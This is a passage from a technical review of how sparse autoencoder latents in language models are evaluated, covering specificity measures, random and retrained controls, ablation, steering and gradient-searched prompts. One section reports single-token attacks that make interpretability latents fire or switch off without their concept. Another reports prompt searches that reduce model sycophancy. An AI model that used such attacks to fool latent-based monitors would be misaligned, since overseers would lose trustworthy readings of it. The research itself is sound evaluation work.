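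The benchmark results show the same conflict. Among dictionaries with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 200, Matryoshka autoencoders did best on absorption, RAVEL and the two tests that remove concepts from classifiers, but slightly worse than others on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues found little difference between several other designs on these tests, even though those designs had been introduced as improvements in reconstruction.

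In the first version of the benchmark, wider dictionaries had better automated interpretability scores but more absorption. Tian and colleagues also found that sensitivity falls with width. These results suggest that a wide dictionary can have latents that are easier to describe but cover less of each concept.

Targeted tests still need checks for side effects. The first version of SAEBench found little absorption in ReLU autoencoders, but after Karvonen and colleagues improved the training, these had the most absorption of all. The earlier result was probably due to many dead latents. SAEBench also includes autoencoders trained on randomly initialised models as a control.

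SAEBench evaluates whole dictionaries. A good result makes it more likely that a latent from the dictionary is useful, but it doesn't show that a particular latent has one meaning.

### Single-token latents

The extreme case of monosemanticity is a latent that responds to only one token and its variants, such as "Ship" and "ship". *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) identifies such latents from the 20 tokens that activate each latent most. One criterion is lexical purity, the share of those 20 tokens that are the most common word or its variants. If 18 of them are "ship" or its variants, the purity is 0.9. Another criterion is how far the top token's activation exceeds those of the other tokens. With strict thresholds, 1.48 per cent of the latents in GPT-2 Small qualified.

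*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examined 3.5 million latents from five models and found that single-token latents are concentrated in the first layer. They were about 46 times as common there in Gemma Scope as in Llama Scope. These latents would score very well on most tests of specificity, but they mainly repeat what the tokenizer already shows. A high average specificity score can therefore mean that a dictionary contains many single-token latents, so comparisons between dictionaries should report how many each contains.

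### Where optimized prompts help

Gradient search can look for a latent's second meaning outside the corpus. If a latent fires on Socrates and Los Angeles but the corpus never mentions Los Angeles, searches from different starting prompts might still find the city. Excluding all tokens related to Socrates would make this more likely, because the search could no longer return to the known meaning.

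Any new trigger still needs testing in ordinary sentences. If several natural sentences about Los Angeles activate the latent and similar ones about Chicago do not, the latent probably does have a second meaning.

Optimized prompts can provide evidence against monosemanticity, but estimating a latent's specificity requires a sample of real text. The maximum activation doesn't measure specificity, because a latent that reaches 20 on Socrates and doesn't activate on anything else has the same maximum as one that also reaches 15 on Los Angeles. The share of searches that end at each meaning depends on the starting prompts and on how easy each trigger is to find, so a meaning that turns up in one search out of ten could account for most of the latent's activations in real text. Even if every search finds the same concept, the latent may have a weaker second meaning that the searches missed.

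### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on whether the aim is to check one latent, screen thousands or compare dictionaries:

| Purpose | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Check one latent closely | Specificity in each activation band, from labelled passages |
| Check that it covers the concept | Sensitivity on a list of known cases, or on generated text |
| Screen thousands of latents for coherence | The intruder test with a language model as judge, or the embedding test if that is too slow |
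| Test a description | Detection and fuzzing, repeated on new samples that include weak activations |
| See whether a labelled concept has its own latent | The Feature Monosemanticity Score |
| Compare activation patterns across labelled concepts | The separability score |
| Study latents in an image model | The MonoSemanticity score, with the same encoder throughout |
| Choose between dictionaries | SAEBench, with attention to the individual results |

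Checking one latent closely across four activation bands requires labelling only 200 short passages, 50 chosen at random from each band. With 50 passages, a measured specificity of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a mostly pure band from a mixed one.

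## Checking that the feature is real and that the model uses it

A latent can score well on ordinary text and still fire on unrelated text that an optimizer finds. It can also be missing from a retrained dictionary, or have almost no effect on the model's output. Each problem needs its own test because a latent can pass one test and fail another.

### Firing without the concept

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much a single token can change which latents fire. They took pairs of unrelated texts, such as a business headline and a sports headline. They used a version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient to replace one token of the first text, or add one at the end, so that its active latents resembled those of the second. They attacked each position separately and averaged the results. They added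 "The previous sentence is about" after each text and read the latents at the last token.

In layer 30 of Gemma 2 9B, a one-token attack nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text's active latents. When the only aim was to reduce overlap with the original text's active latents, 20 to 30 per cent of them stayed active. Attacks on individual latents succeeded for more than 60 per cent of the chosen latents, and for about 90 per cent when the aim was to switch a latent off. They consistently failed to switch on the latents that responded least to the original text, probably because many of those were dead.

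The attacks seemed to change the model's own representations of the text very little. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect the overall topic or tone of each text, such as whether a request was harmful. The attacks raised the share of cases that the probes missed by at most 4.5 percentage points.

The 60 per cent figure is not a false-alarm rate, though, because an attack counted as successful whenever the latent switched on or off, whatever the new token meant. If someone replaces a word in a business headline with "football" and a sports latent fires, the latent is working correctly. The probes would not detect the mention of football, because they tracked only the main topic.

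Ordinary rewording affected single latents much less. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini produce 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. About 30 per cent of the most active latents changed, but the few that had been most active on the original text never switched off. A description based on strong activations in real text should therefore still hold after small changes of wording.

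### Interference in optimized prompts

The interference described earlier is one reason why a latent can fire without its concept. Suppose an activation is a sum of feature directions vⱼ with strengths aⱼ. The pre-activation of latent i is then

zᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼ (wᵢ · vⱼ) + bᵢ

Unrelated features usually contribute little to the pre-activation. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative. Suppose the latent's own concept would add 10 to the pre-activation, and 50 unrelated features are each active at strength 10. Some raise the pre-activation and others lower it, so together they typically change it by only about 1.5.

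An optimizer can search for features that all raise the activation. If 50 features each had a similarity of 0.04 with the encoder row, together they would add 20, twice as much as the real concept. About 3 per cent of random directions overlap that much with the row, so a model with tens of thousands of features would have hundreds that do. Real features are not random directions, and no prompt can combine them freely, but a search for high activation will favour any combination that comes close to this.

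This is a further reason to distrust an unreadable prompt with a high activation. Replacing its tokens one at a time can help find the cause. If one word accounts for most of the activation, that word is a candidate trigger to test in ordinary sentences. If every replacement lowers the activation a little, the cause may be interference, although a latent for a broad topic can behave the same way. If the latent fires only on the original string, the prompt should not change the latent's description.

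### Random dictionaries

A meaningless dictionary might also produce latents that are easy to describe. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) by training autoencoders with some weights fixed at random values. They used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens.

The table compares three such autoencoders with a normal one. The variance figures are for JumpReLU, and the other two columns are for BatchTopK. Probing accuracy measures how well the best single latent classifies text. The editing score comes from RAVEL, the test of whether one fact about a city can be changed without changing others.

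| Autoencoder | What stays random | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each decoder direction keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start | 0.79 | – | Up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | All decoder directions | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | All encoder rows | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

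Descriptions of the soft-frozen latents predicted activations with 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for those of the fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics cannot certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They criticise the metrics but do not reject sparse autoencoders.

The soft-frozen dictionary is only partly random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature, about 30 times the typical value for a random direction. The autoencoder with a frozen decoder still learns its encoder freely, so its latents can respond to real patterns in the text even though their decoder directions are random. Only freezing the encoder fixes what each latent detects, apart from its threshold. The autoencoder with a frozen encoder did clearly worse on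 most measures, and only about 30 per cent of its latents had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5.

That distinction matters for gradient ascent, which relies on the encoder. The results show that a good description score is almost no evidence that the decoder direction is right, but they give little reason to think that a trained encoder row is no better than a random one. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) also found that, in vision models, trained autoencoders reconstructed every layer better than those with random decoders while using fewer active latents.

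Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders recover known features. They generated data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 features with a similarity above 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in language, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three designs 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all of the recovered features were the most frequent ones, so latents for rare concepts need the most checking.

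### Randomly initialized models

Another control trains the autoencoder as usual, but on a randomized language model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used this control with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the largest model, fuzzing scores for latents from the trained and randomized versions overlapped. The scores fell to about chance only when each occurrence of a token received a new random embedding, so that repeated occurrences no longer shared an embedding.

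A random network still receives the same vector every time a word occurs, so an autoencoder can learn latents for individual words, which are very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that latents from randomized models mostly fired on one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The description scores did not reflect this difference.

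Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that description scores differed between trained and random one-layer models. Heap and colleagues also found a gap between the scores in small models, but it narrowed as the models grew. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarizes replies from several interpretability researchers, who accepted the result but thought the automated description pipeline explained part of it.

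A useful control for a single latent is to run the same gradient search on a few random encoder rows of the same length. The prompts found for the latent should have more in common than those found for the random rows, and they should keep more of their activation when the search is restricted to fluent text.

### Retraining with another seed

Training a second autoencoder on the same activations, and seeing whether it finds the same latent, can help test whether that latent represents something in the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differ only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. In dictionaries of 131,000 latents for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features appeared under different seeds. ReLU autoencoders were more stable than TopK ones, even at the same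 sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break down activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent comes back. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. For a latent in one of them, the reappearance rate is

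p = (number of other autoencoders with a decoder direction at cosine similarity 0.7 or more) / 95

The average rate was about 0.75. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. The result is much higher than 30 per cent, but it comes from a smaller model and a dictionary an eighth as wide. A similarity of 0.7 is also a loose match, since projecting one direction onto the other keeps only about half of its squared length.

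Automated descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9 per cent of unstable latents and 11.3 per cent of stable ones, while the word "phrase" appeared for 4.1 per cent of unstable latents and 32.0 per cent of stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the descriptions alone with 88 per cent accuracy. Switching off unstable latents also harmed the model's predictions much less than switching off stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity.

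A latent that fails to reappear isn't necessarily noise. The unstable latents of different runs covered much the same region of activation space but divided it differently. In four dimensions, for example, one run might learn the four coordinate axes, and another might learn (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and three similar directions at right angles to it. Each direction in one set would have a similarity of 0.5 or -0.5 with each direction in the other, so no latent would count as a match, although both sets cover the same space. In such a case, the region may be a property of the model, while the individual latents, and the prompts that gradient ascent finds for them, depend on the seed.

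### Training on more data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) asked how much training data a dictionary needs. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared them with reference autoencoders trained on 500 million.

Reconstruction came close to the reference with little data, but the features needed far more data to converge. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched one in the reference rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million. Description scores did not follow either pattern, and were sometimes higher with less data. Ghosh and colleagues prove that even unlimited data would guarantee a match only if the training objective had a single best dictionary and training found it.

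*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes a more extreme case. With limited computing power, reconstruction appeared to have converged, but the similarity between decoders from different seeds was within 1.5 per cent of the similarity expected between random dictionaries. The seed test is therefore still needed when reconstruction error is low.

Someone studying a few latents in a small model can train two or three more autoencoders, look for close matches in each, and run the search on those matches too. If the searches produced similar prompts, that would be stronger evidence than several searches on one latent, because it would not depend on a single encoder row. Retraining may take too much compute for a large model. Another public dictionary for the same layer is a rougher substitute, because a missing match could reflect a difference in width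 or training.

### Ablation, steering and attribution

A latent can reappear in every run and still have no role in the behaviour of interest. Three methods estimate its effect on the model's output, using the latent's activation fᵢ and its decoder direction dᵢ:

| Method | Calculation | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Replace x with x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ | What the latent contributes on this text |
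| Steering | Replace x with x + α dᵢ | What extra activity along the direction would do |
| Gradient-based attribution | Compute fᵢ(x) dᵢ · ∇ₓm | Roughly how much the latent adds to an output score m |

Here ∇ₓm is the gradient of the output score with respect to the activation, not the gradient that a prompt search follows. If a latent fires at 5 and dᵢ · ∇ₓm is 0.2, ablating the latent should lower the score by about 1. The true drop can differ because later layers are not linear. Attribution needs only one backward pass to estimate the effect of every latent.

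Ablation tests more directly than steering whether the model uses a latent on a given text. Steering, the method behind Anthropic's best-known demonstrations, can push activations to values that no text would produce, and it depends on the latent being labelled correctly. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) steered much better with public Gemma dictionaries by using labelled data to choose latents, although prompting still worked better overall.

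An effect also has to be specific. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures specificity by dividing the change in the intended output by the average change in all the others. If ablating a latent lowers the intended output by 0.8 and changes the others by 0.05 on average, the specificity is 16. A value near 1 means the intervention changed the intended output about as much as the others.

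Steering with random directions shows how often an effect appears by chance, which depends on what counts as an effect. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the characters that a chat model can adopt, 40 to 72 per cent of random directions passed the initial test for a steering effect, depending on the layer. But most of those effects were incoherent, and none of the random directions brought out the model's usual assistant character, whereas some latents did. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) tested for a narrower effect, the appearance of a particular kind of placeholder text. Suppressing three latents together produced this text in 4 of 12 answers to a recipe prompt, compared with 2 of 400 for random directions.

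Attribution needs controls as well. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) used attribution to count the latents in a dictionary that affect the output. The count was 328 for the trained dictionary, 225 with a random decoder, and 3,040 with a random encoder, because a random encoder makes nearly every latent fire. A latent can therefore have a high attribution score but no clear meaning.

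### An audit in question answering

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether latents that predict wrong answers also cause them, using two Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its main measure was the margin, the score of the correct answer letter minus that of the highest-scoring wrong letter.

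Many latents predicted errors for superficial reasons. Some responded to the letter of the correct option, the layout of the prompt, the order of the answers or the topic of the question. Nourbakhsh and colleagues screened for all of these by rewriting each question with different templates and answer orders. Of 81,304 candidates, counted separately for each layer and dictionary, 2,205 passed this screening and the other eligibility checks. They kept the 300 with the strongest evidence and then used a simple form of attribution to choose 55:

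fᵢ dᵢ · (u_correct − u_wrong)

Here u is the direction that the model uses to score an answer letter. If a latent fires at 5 and its direction has a dot product of 0.1 with the correct letter's u and 0.3 with the wrong letter's, the result is 5 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −1, so the latent directly favours the wrong answer. This leaves out any effect that passes through later layers.

They then changed one latent at a time, setting it to zero, setting it to its average, or raising it by one of three amounts. On the tokens of the question and the answer options, changing the chosen latents moved the margin by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random active latents. It also corrected 0.189 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 0.058 per cent for the random latents. At the last token of the prompt, however, changing the random latents had the larger effect.

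In 41,280 trials on question and option tokens, the interventions turned 35 wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones. Raising a latent further did not reliably strengthen the effect, since the margin change grew steadily in only about half of the cases. The latents influence the choice between answers, but knowing that a latent predicts errors is not enough to fix those errors. Errors may depend on many latents at once, which tests of one latent at a time would not reveal.

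An adapted version of HalluSAE, a method for detecting made-up statements, found latents with a much larger effect, an average margin change of 1.76. The data did not show that these latents corrected more errors than the others. About 95 per cent of them failed the screening for superficial causes, and the typical one was active in 58 per cent of cases, against about 0.13 per cent for the chosen latents. A latent can therefore have a large effect on the output even if it is active in most cases.

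*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) found a similar gap between association and effect. Its test of whether a latent is associated with a particular next token rejected every artificial feature, including random directions and scrambled latents. But among the real latents that passed, a strong association only imperfectly predicted the effect of intervening on the latent.

### What the weights show

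The model's weights also show what a latent does, without any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare a latent's encoder row with every token's embedding to find the tokens that would directly activate it. They compare its decoder direction with the vectors that score each possible next token to find the tokens it promotes. They also calculate how the decoder direction would affect attention in the next layer, either by changing which positions the current position attends to or by making later positions attend to it more.

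One latent in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". Liu and Deng count a latent as semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. By this standard, about a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 promote a coherent group of words. The exact share depends on the cut-offs, which were set at the median of one layer, so the trend across layers is more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, latents in early layers mostly respond to input words, while those in late layers mostly promote output words.

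They checked the predictions by ablation. In each tested layer, they ablated 100 semantic latents and measured the change in the score of the word that each latent should promote most. For comparison, they ablated a non-semantic latent that fired at the same position and had a matched norm. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, with a median change of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the non-semantic latent. Each test used the text that activated the latent most, so the effect on ordinary text is probably smaller.

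A latent with a clear optimized prompt may still steer poorly, because the words its encoder detects may differ from the words its decoder promotes. A latent may also mainly affect attention and promote no recognizable words. Reading the promoted words first helps in choosing which output to measure, because a test on the wrong output would miss a real effect.

### Searching for prompts that change behaviour

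Gradient ascent can also look for text that changes what the model does. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, use it to find short prompts that reduce unwanted behaviour. Their method SAEGA first compares each latent's average activation on examples with the behaviour, aᵢ⁺, and without it, aᵢ⁻. It takes the 20 latents with the largest differences and combines their encoder rows into one direction:

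v = Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻) wᵢ

The search then maximizes

f(t) = −(e(t) · v) / ‖e(t)‖

where e(t) is the activation at the last token. A fluency penalty completes the objective, and the search itself is Evolutionary Prompt Optimization. Saini and colleagues test each eight-token candidate together with a changing set of questions, so that the prompt works on more than one. A second method, RESGA, is the same except that v is the difference between the average activations themselves, with no autoencoder involved.

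They tried both on three tasks: sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's opinion even when it is wrong; hallucination, measured by multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions; and myopic reward, or preferring a quick gain to a better long-term outcome. The table shows the average percentage of the time that the three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, preferred the unwanted answer. ProTeGi is a method in which GPT-4o criticizes and rewrites prompts. The last three rows are ablations of the new methods.

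| Method | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Myopic reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 80.2 | 51.5 | 55.7 | 62.43 |
| Handwritten prompt | 74.2 | 46.9 | 45.3 | 55.45 |
| ProTeGi | 60.8 | 44.5 | 37.0 | 47.44 |
| RESGA | 54.4 | 45.9 | 37.2 | 45.83 |
| SAEGA | 56.8 | 45.6 | 36.8 | 46.44 |
| Random direction for v | 80.1 | 69.1 | 53.3 | 67.49 |
| Random token swaps, no gradient | 71.9 | 49.9 | 51.2 | 57.66 |
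| Answer scores as the objective | 62.7 | 48.8 | 49.3 | 53.60 |

The ablations show that both the direction and the gradient matter. With a random direction, the prompts did worse on average than no prompt. The autoencoder made little difference, since RESGA, which doesn't use one, did about as well as SAEGA. RESGA's small lead comes entirely from sycophancy in Gemma, where it scored 62.65 and SAEGA scored 70.70.

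The sycophancy scores need careful interpretation. The target is 50 per cent, where the model agrees and disagrees equally often, but a prompt that made the model ignore the question and answer at random would also score 50 per cent. Saini and colleagues describe SAEGA's results on this task as statistically indistinguishable from random choice.

Some prompts worked by token priming. The unwanted answer often had the same letter, such as "A", and the search found prompts that contained the other letter, as in "apol al al b". Models tend to repeat earlier tokens, so this raises the probability of answering "B" without changing how the model judges the question. Saini and colleagues saw this mainly with RESGA and report that SAEGA's prompts more often raised the probability of words such as "However" and "But". Yet one of SAEGA's example prompts for myopic reward in Llama contains "Answerologists: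 B". Shuffling the answer letters in the evaluation would show how much of the improvement comes from priming.

Even without priming, we could learn little about any single latent from the results. SAEGA optimizes a weighted sum of 20 pre-activations, and the sum can fall while some of the latents fire more strongly. Suppose two latents have weights 2 and 1, and both pre-activations start at 3, for a total of 9. If the first drops to −2 and the second rises to 5, the total falls to 1. This is a large improvement in the search objective, although the second latent is now more active. Part of the improvement also comes from pushing the first pre-activation from 0 to −2, which changes nothing because the latent is already inactive at 0.

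Saini and colleagues report that SAEGA suppressed the latents most correlated with sycophancy and left unrelated ones largely unchanged. This shows that the search met its objective, but the behaviour could have changed for another reason. A more direct test would run the search on one latent at a time. The researcher would then use the resulting prompt while restoring that latent to its original activation. If the unwanted behaviour returned, and restoring a random latent did not bring it back, the prompt would be working at least partly through the targeted latent.

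## Comparison with the dictionary-learning results of Anthropic and others

Four studies from 2023 and 2024 established sparse autoencoders as a way to study language models, and none of them used gradient ascent to find inputs. The researchers read corpus passages, scored descriptions of latents automatically, and changed latents to see how the output responded. The two 2023 studies, by Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al., were published within a month of each other and used small models. In 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al.) and a study from OpenAI applied the method to commercial models.

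| Study | Model | Latents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M and 410M | 1,024 in the main 70M dictionary | Automated description scores, patching on one task |
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer with 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072, mainly 4,096 | Close study of a few latents, blinded human ratings |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1, 4 and 34 million | Top passages, ratings by a language model, steering |
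| OpenAI | GPT-2 Small and GPT-4 | Up to 16 million | Prediction loss, probes, automated descriptions |

### Small models in 2023

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether latents are easier to interpret than other directions in the same activations. They took 150 directions of each kind, had GPT-4 describe them, and measured how well each description predicted the activations. In the early layers, latents scored far above single coordinates, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 the latents scored about the same as the ICA directions, and in the final layer they scored barely higher than the alternatives.

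The scores were also low in absolute terms. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, where 1 is a perfect prediction. GPT-4 described the latent with the negative score as responding to "actions performed by a subject or object", a description that fits almost any sentence.

Their other test measured whether latents isolate the part of an activation that drives one behaviour. After "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should answer "Bob". The researchers ran Pythia-410M on the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", recorded the latents in layer 11, and copied some of those values into the run on the original. Copying a few latents moved the output closer to the "Vanessa" output than copying the same number of PCA directions did. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no advantage over PCA.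 But the sparser dictionaries reconstructed activations less accurately, so their edits stopped further short of the "Vanessa" output however many latents the researchers copied.

Bricken and colleagues chose a much simpler model and studied its latents far more closely. They trained on 8 billion activations and found that the latents seemed sharper with more data. They preferred a plain autoencoder to stronger dictionary-learning algorithms because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access. The same concern applies to methods that optimize a separate code for each activation.

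One of the latents they studied in detail responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this latent fires. Its decoder direction makes Arabic tokens more likely, and no single neuron behaves the same way. A dictionary for a second model, trained from a different seed, contained a close match. These results cover most of the tests in the previous two sections, for a concept that a computer can identify from the characters alone.

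Other latents were harder to interpret from the passages that activated them. Three fired on base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. One fired more on the letters, another fired more on the digits, and the third fired on strings that decode to ordinary text, a pattern nobody would notice without decoding them. A gradient search would have left the same difficulty, since its output would also have been an unreadable string.

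An annotator rated latents and neurons on a 14-point rubric without knowing which were which. The examples covered the whole range of activation strengths, which avoids the main weakness of reading only the passages that activate a feature most strongly. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, because the annotator could not form any hypothesis about the median neuron. These ratings come from one person and cover one layer of a very small model.

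### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

It was unclear whether these results would carry over to a full-size model. Templeton and colleagues studied the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, because they expected to find abstract concepts there. They first ran many smaller experiments to decide how to divide a compute budget between latents and training steps. The training loss fell roughly as a power law with compute, and the optimal number of latents grew somewhat faster than the optimal number of training steps.

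Many of the resulting latents were much more abstract than one for Arabic letters. One fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another fires on both insecure code and discussions of it. To check specificity, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text on which a latent fired matched its description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They chose the four latents in this test for their simple meanings, so the scores cannot be generalized to the whole dictionary.

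The steering results attracted the most attention. When the researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. No ordinary text would produce an activation that high, so the experiment gives little evidence about what the latent does at normal strength. Steering a latent for errors in code was more informative, because raising and suppressing it had opposite effects that both fit its description. Raising it made the model predict an error message for correct code, and suppressing it on faulty code made the model predict the output that the code would have produced without the bug.

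Templeton and colleagues also found latents for deception, power-seeking and flattery. They warn against reading much into the existence of such latents, since a model has to represent lying in order to understand a story about a liar.

Even the largest dictionary had poor coverage. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2 per cent of the latents in the 1-million dictionary never fired, as did 35 per cent in the 4-million dictionary and 65 per cent in the 34-million one. That leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents, so the last eightfold increase in dictionary size only roughly quadrupled the number of live latents. Some of the latents that never fired may just fire rarely, since one that fires on one token in 100 million has only about a 10 per cent chance of firing in a sample of that size.

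The largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it occurred in the training data. The researchers estimated that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. They thought that finding every feature this way could take more compute than training the model had taken.

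An OpenAI team led by Leo Gao reduced the share of dead latents. Their 2024 paper, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the TopK rule to this field, along with an auxiliary loss that later dictionaries also use to prevent dead latents. Their largest autoencoder had 16 million latents, only 7 per cent of them dead, and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. The team described latents with an automatic method that builds simple token patterns from activating passages and checks how well the patterns predict new activations. They acknowledged that many latents had no clear pattern, or also fired on text unrelated to the concept they usually seemed to encode.

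### How much of the model the dictionary captures

OpenAI also tested GPT-4 with the 16-million-latent dictionary's reconstruction in place of the original activations. The model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of its compute. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that this is normal, and that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a residual stream usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with at most a tenth of the compute, and sometimes with only 1 per cent.

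Most papers hid this, in Bushnaq's view, by reporting the loss on a linear scale. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.2 with the autoencoder inserted and to 12 if the layer's activations are all set to zero. The usual measure is then

loss recovered = (12 − 2.2) / (12 − 2.0) = 98 per cent

Suppose that further training could remove only 0.3 of the original loss, and that each tenfold increase in compute cuts this removable part by 30 per cent. The autoencoder raises it from 0.3 to 0.5. A model trained with about 27 times less compute would have the same loss. In this invented example, the dictionary recovers 98 per cent of the loss but still leaves out much of what the model learned.

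Gao largely agreed with Bushnaq and called the usual measure misleading. He also wanted to measure whether one can explain exactly when each latent fires. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, accepted the point too but guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway. Both can be right, because a dictionary that misses many features may still contain a good latent for the one under study, though it cannot show that the model has no representation of something.

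Gradient search does nothing for this problem, because a concept without a latent gives the search nothing to maximize.

### Dataset search and gradient search compared

The large studies had a practical reason to rely on corpus passages. ADAPT, the search method with the highest activations so far, takes about 80 seconds per latent on Gemma 2 2B with one GPU:

| Number of latents | Time for one ADAPT run each, on one GPU |
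|---|---|
| 1 | 80 seconds |
| 100 | 2.2 hours |
| 16,384 | 15 days |
| 34 million | 86 years |

Leaving out the dead latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary would reduce the last figure to about 30 years. But Claude 3 Sonnet is probably much larger than Gemma 2 2B, so each search would take longer, and repeating it from different starting prompts would multiply the time again. One pass over a corpus, by contrast, covers every latent at once.

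The break-even point depends on the size of the corpus. If a pass over the corpus takes ten GPU-hours, it uses as much compute as 450 ADAPT runs, enough for 90 latents at five runs each. For fewer than 90 latents, searching takes less compute than scanning. If someone has already published the top passages, as Neuronpedia has for many open dictionaries, no new scan is needed, and the search is worth running only for what it adds to those passages.

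| | Dataset search | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|
| What it finds | Real passages at every level of activation | A few texts with very high activation |
| Coverage | Every latent, but only text in the corpus | One latent per run, but any text the tokenizer allows |
| Evidence for one concept | A sample across activation levels can estimate specificity | An unrelated trigger counts against it; finding none proves little |
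| Typical errors | Missing rare triggers, mistaking a habit of the corpus for the concept | Gibberish, interference from other features, searches that get stuck |
| Cost | One pass for the whole dictionary | About 80 seconds per latent on a 2-billion-parameter model |
| Access needed | The model's activations | The model's weights, for the gradient |

Outside researchers have done little input optimization on commercial models because they cannot compute a gradient through Claude or GPT-4 (last row). Anthropic and OpenAI did not include it in their studies. Nobody outside those companies can check whether the Golden Gate Bridge latent has a second trigger that is absent from the corpus.

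Gradient search is the better choice for a few very important latents, such as one that a monitoring system will rely on. It also helps when the trigger is so rare that it is unlikely to appear in the corpus. If a phrase occurs once in a billion tokens, a scan of 10 million tokens has a 1 per cent chance of including it. Gradient search might assemble the phrase from its parts, although rare latents have been among the hardest for other kinds of text search.

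The remaining case is a direction with no stored passages, such as a probe, a steering vector or a difference between two averages. Dictionaries, by contrast, usually have a published list of top examples. Scanning a corpus for a single direction loses most of the advantage of scanning, which comes from spreading the computation over many directions.

### Weak results on practical tasks

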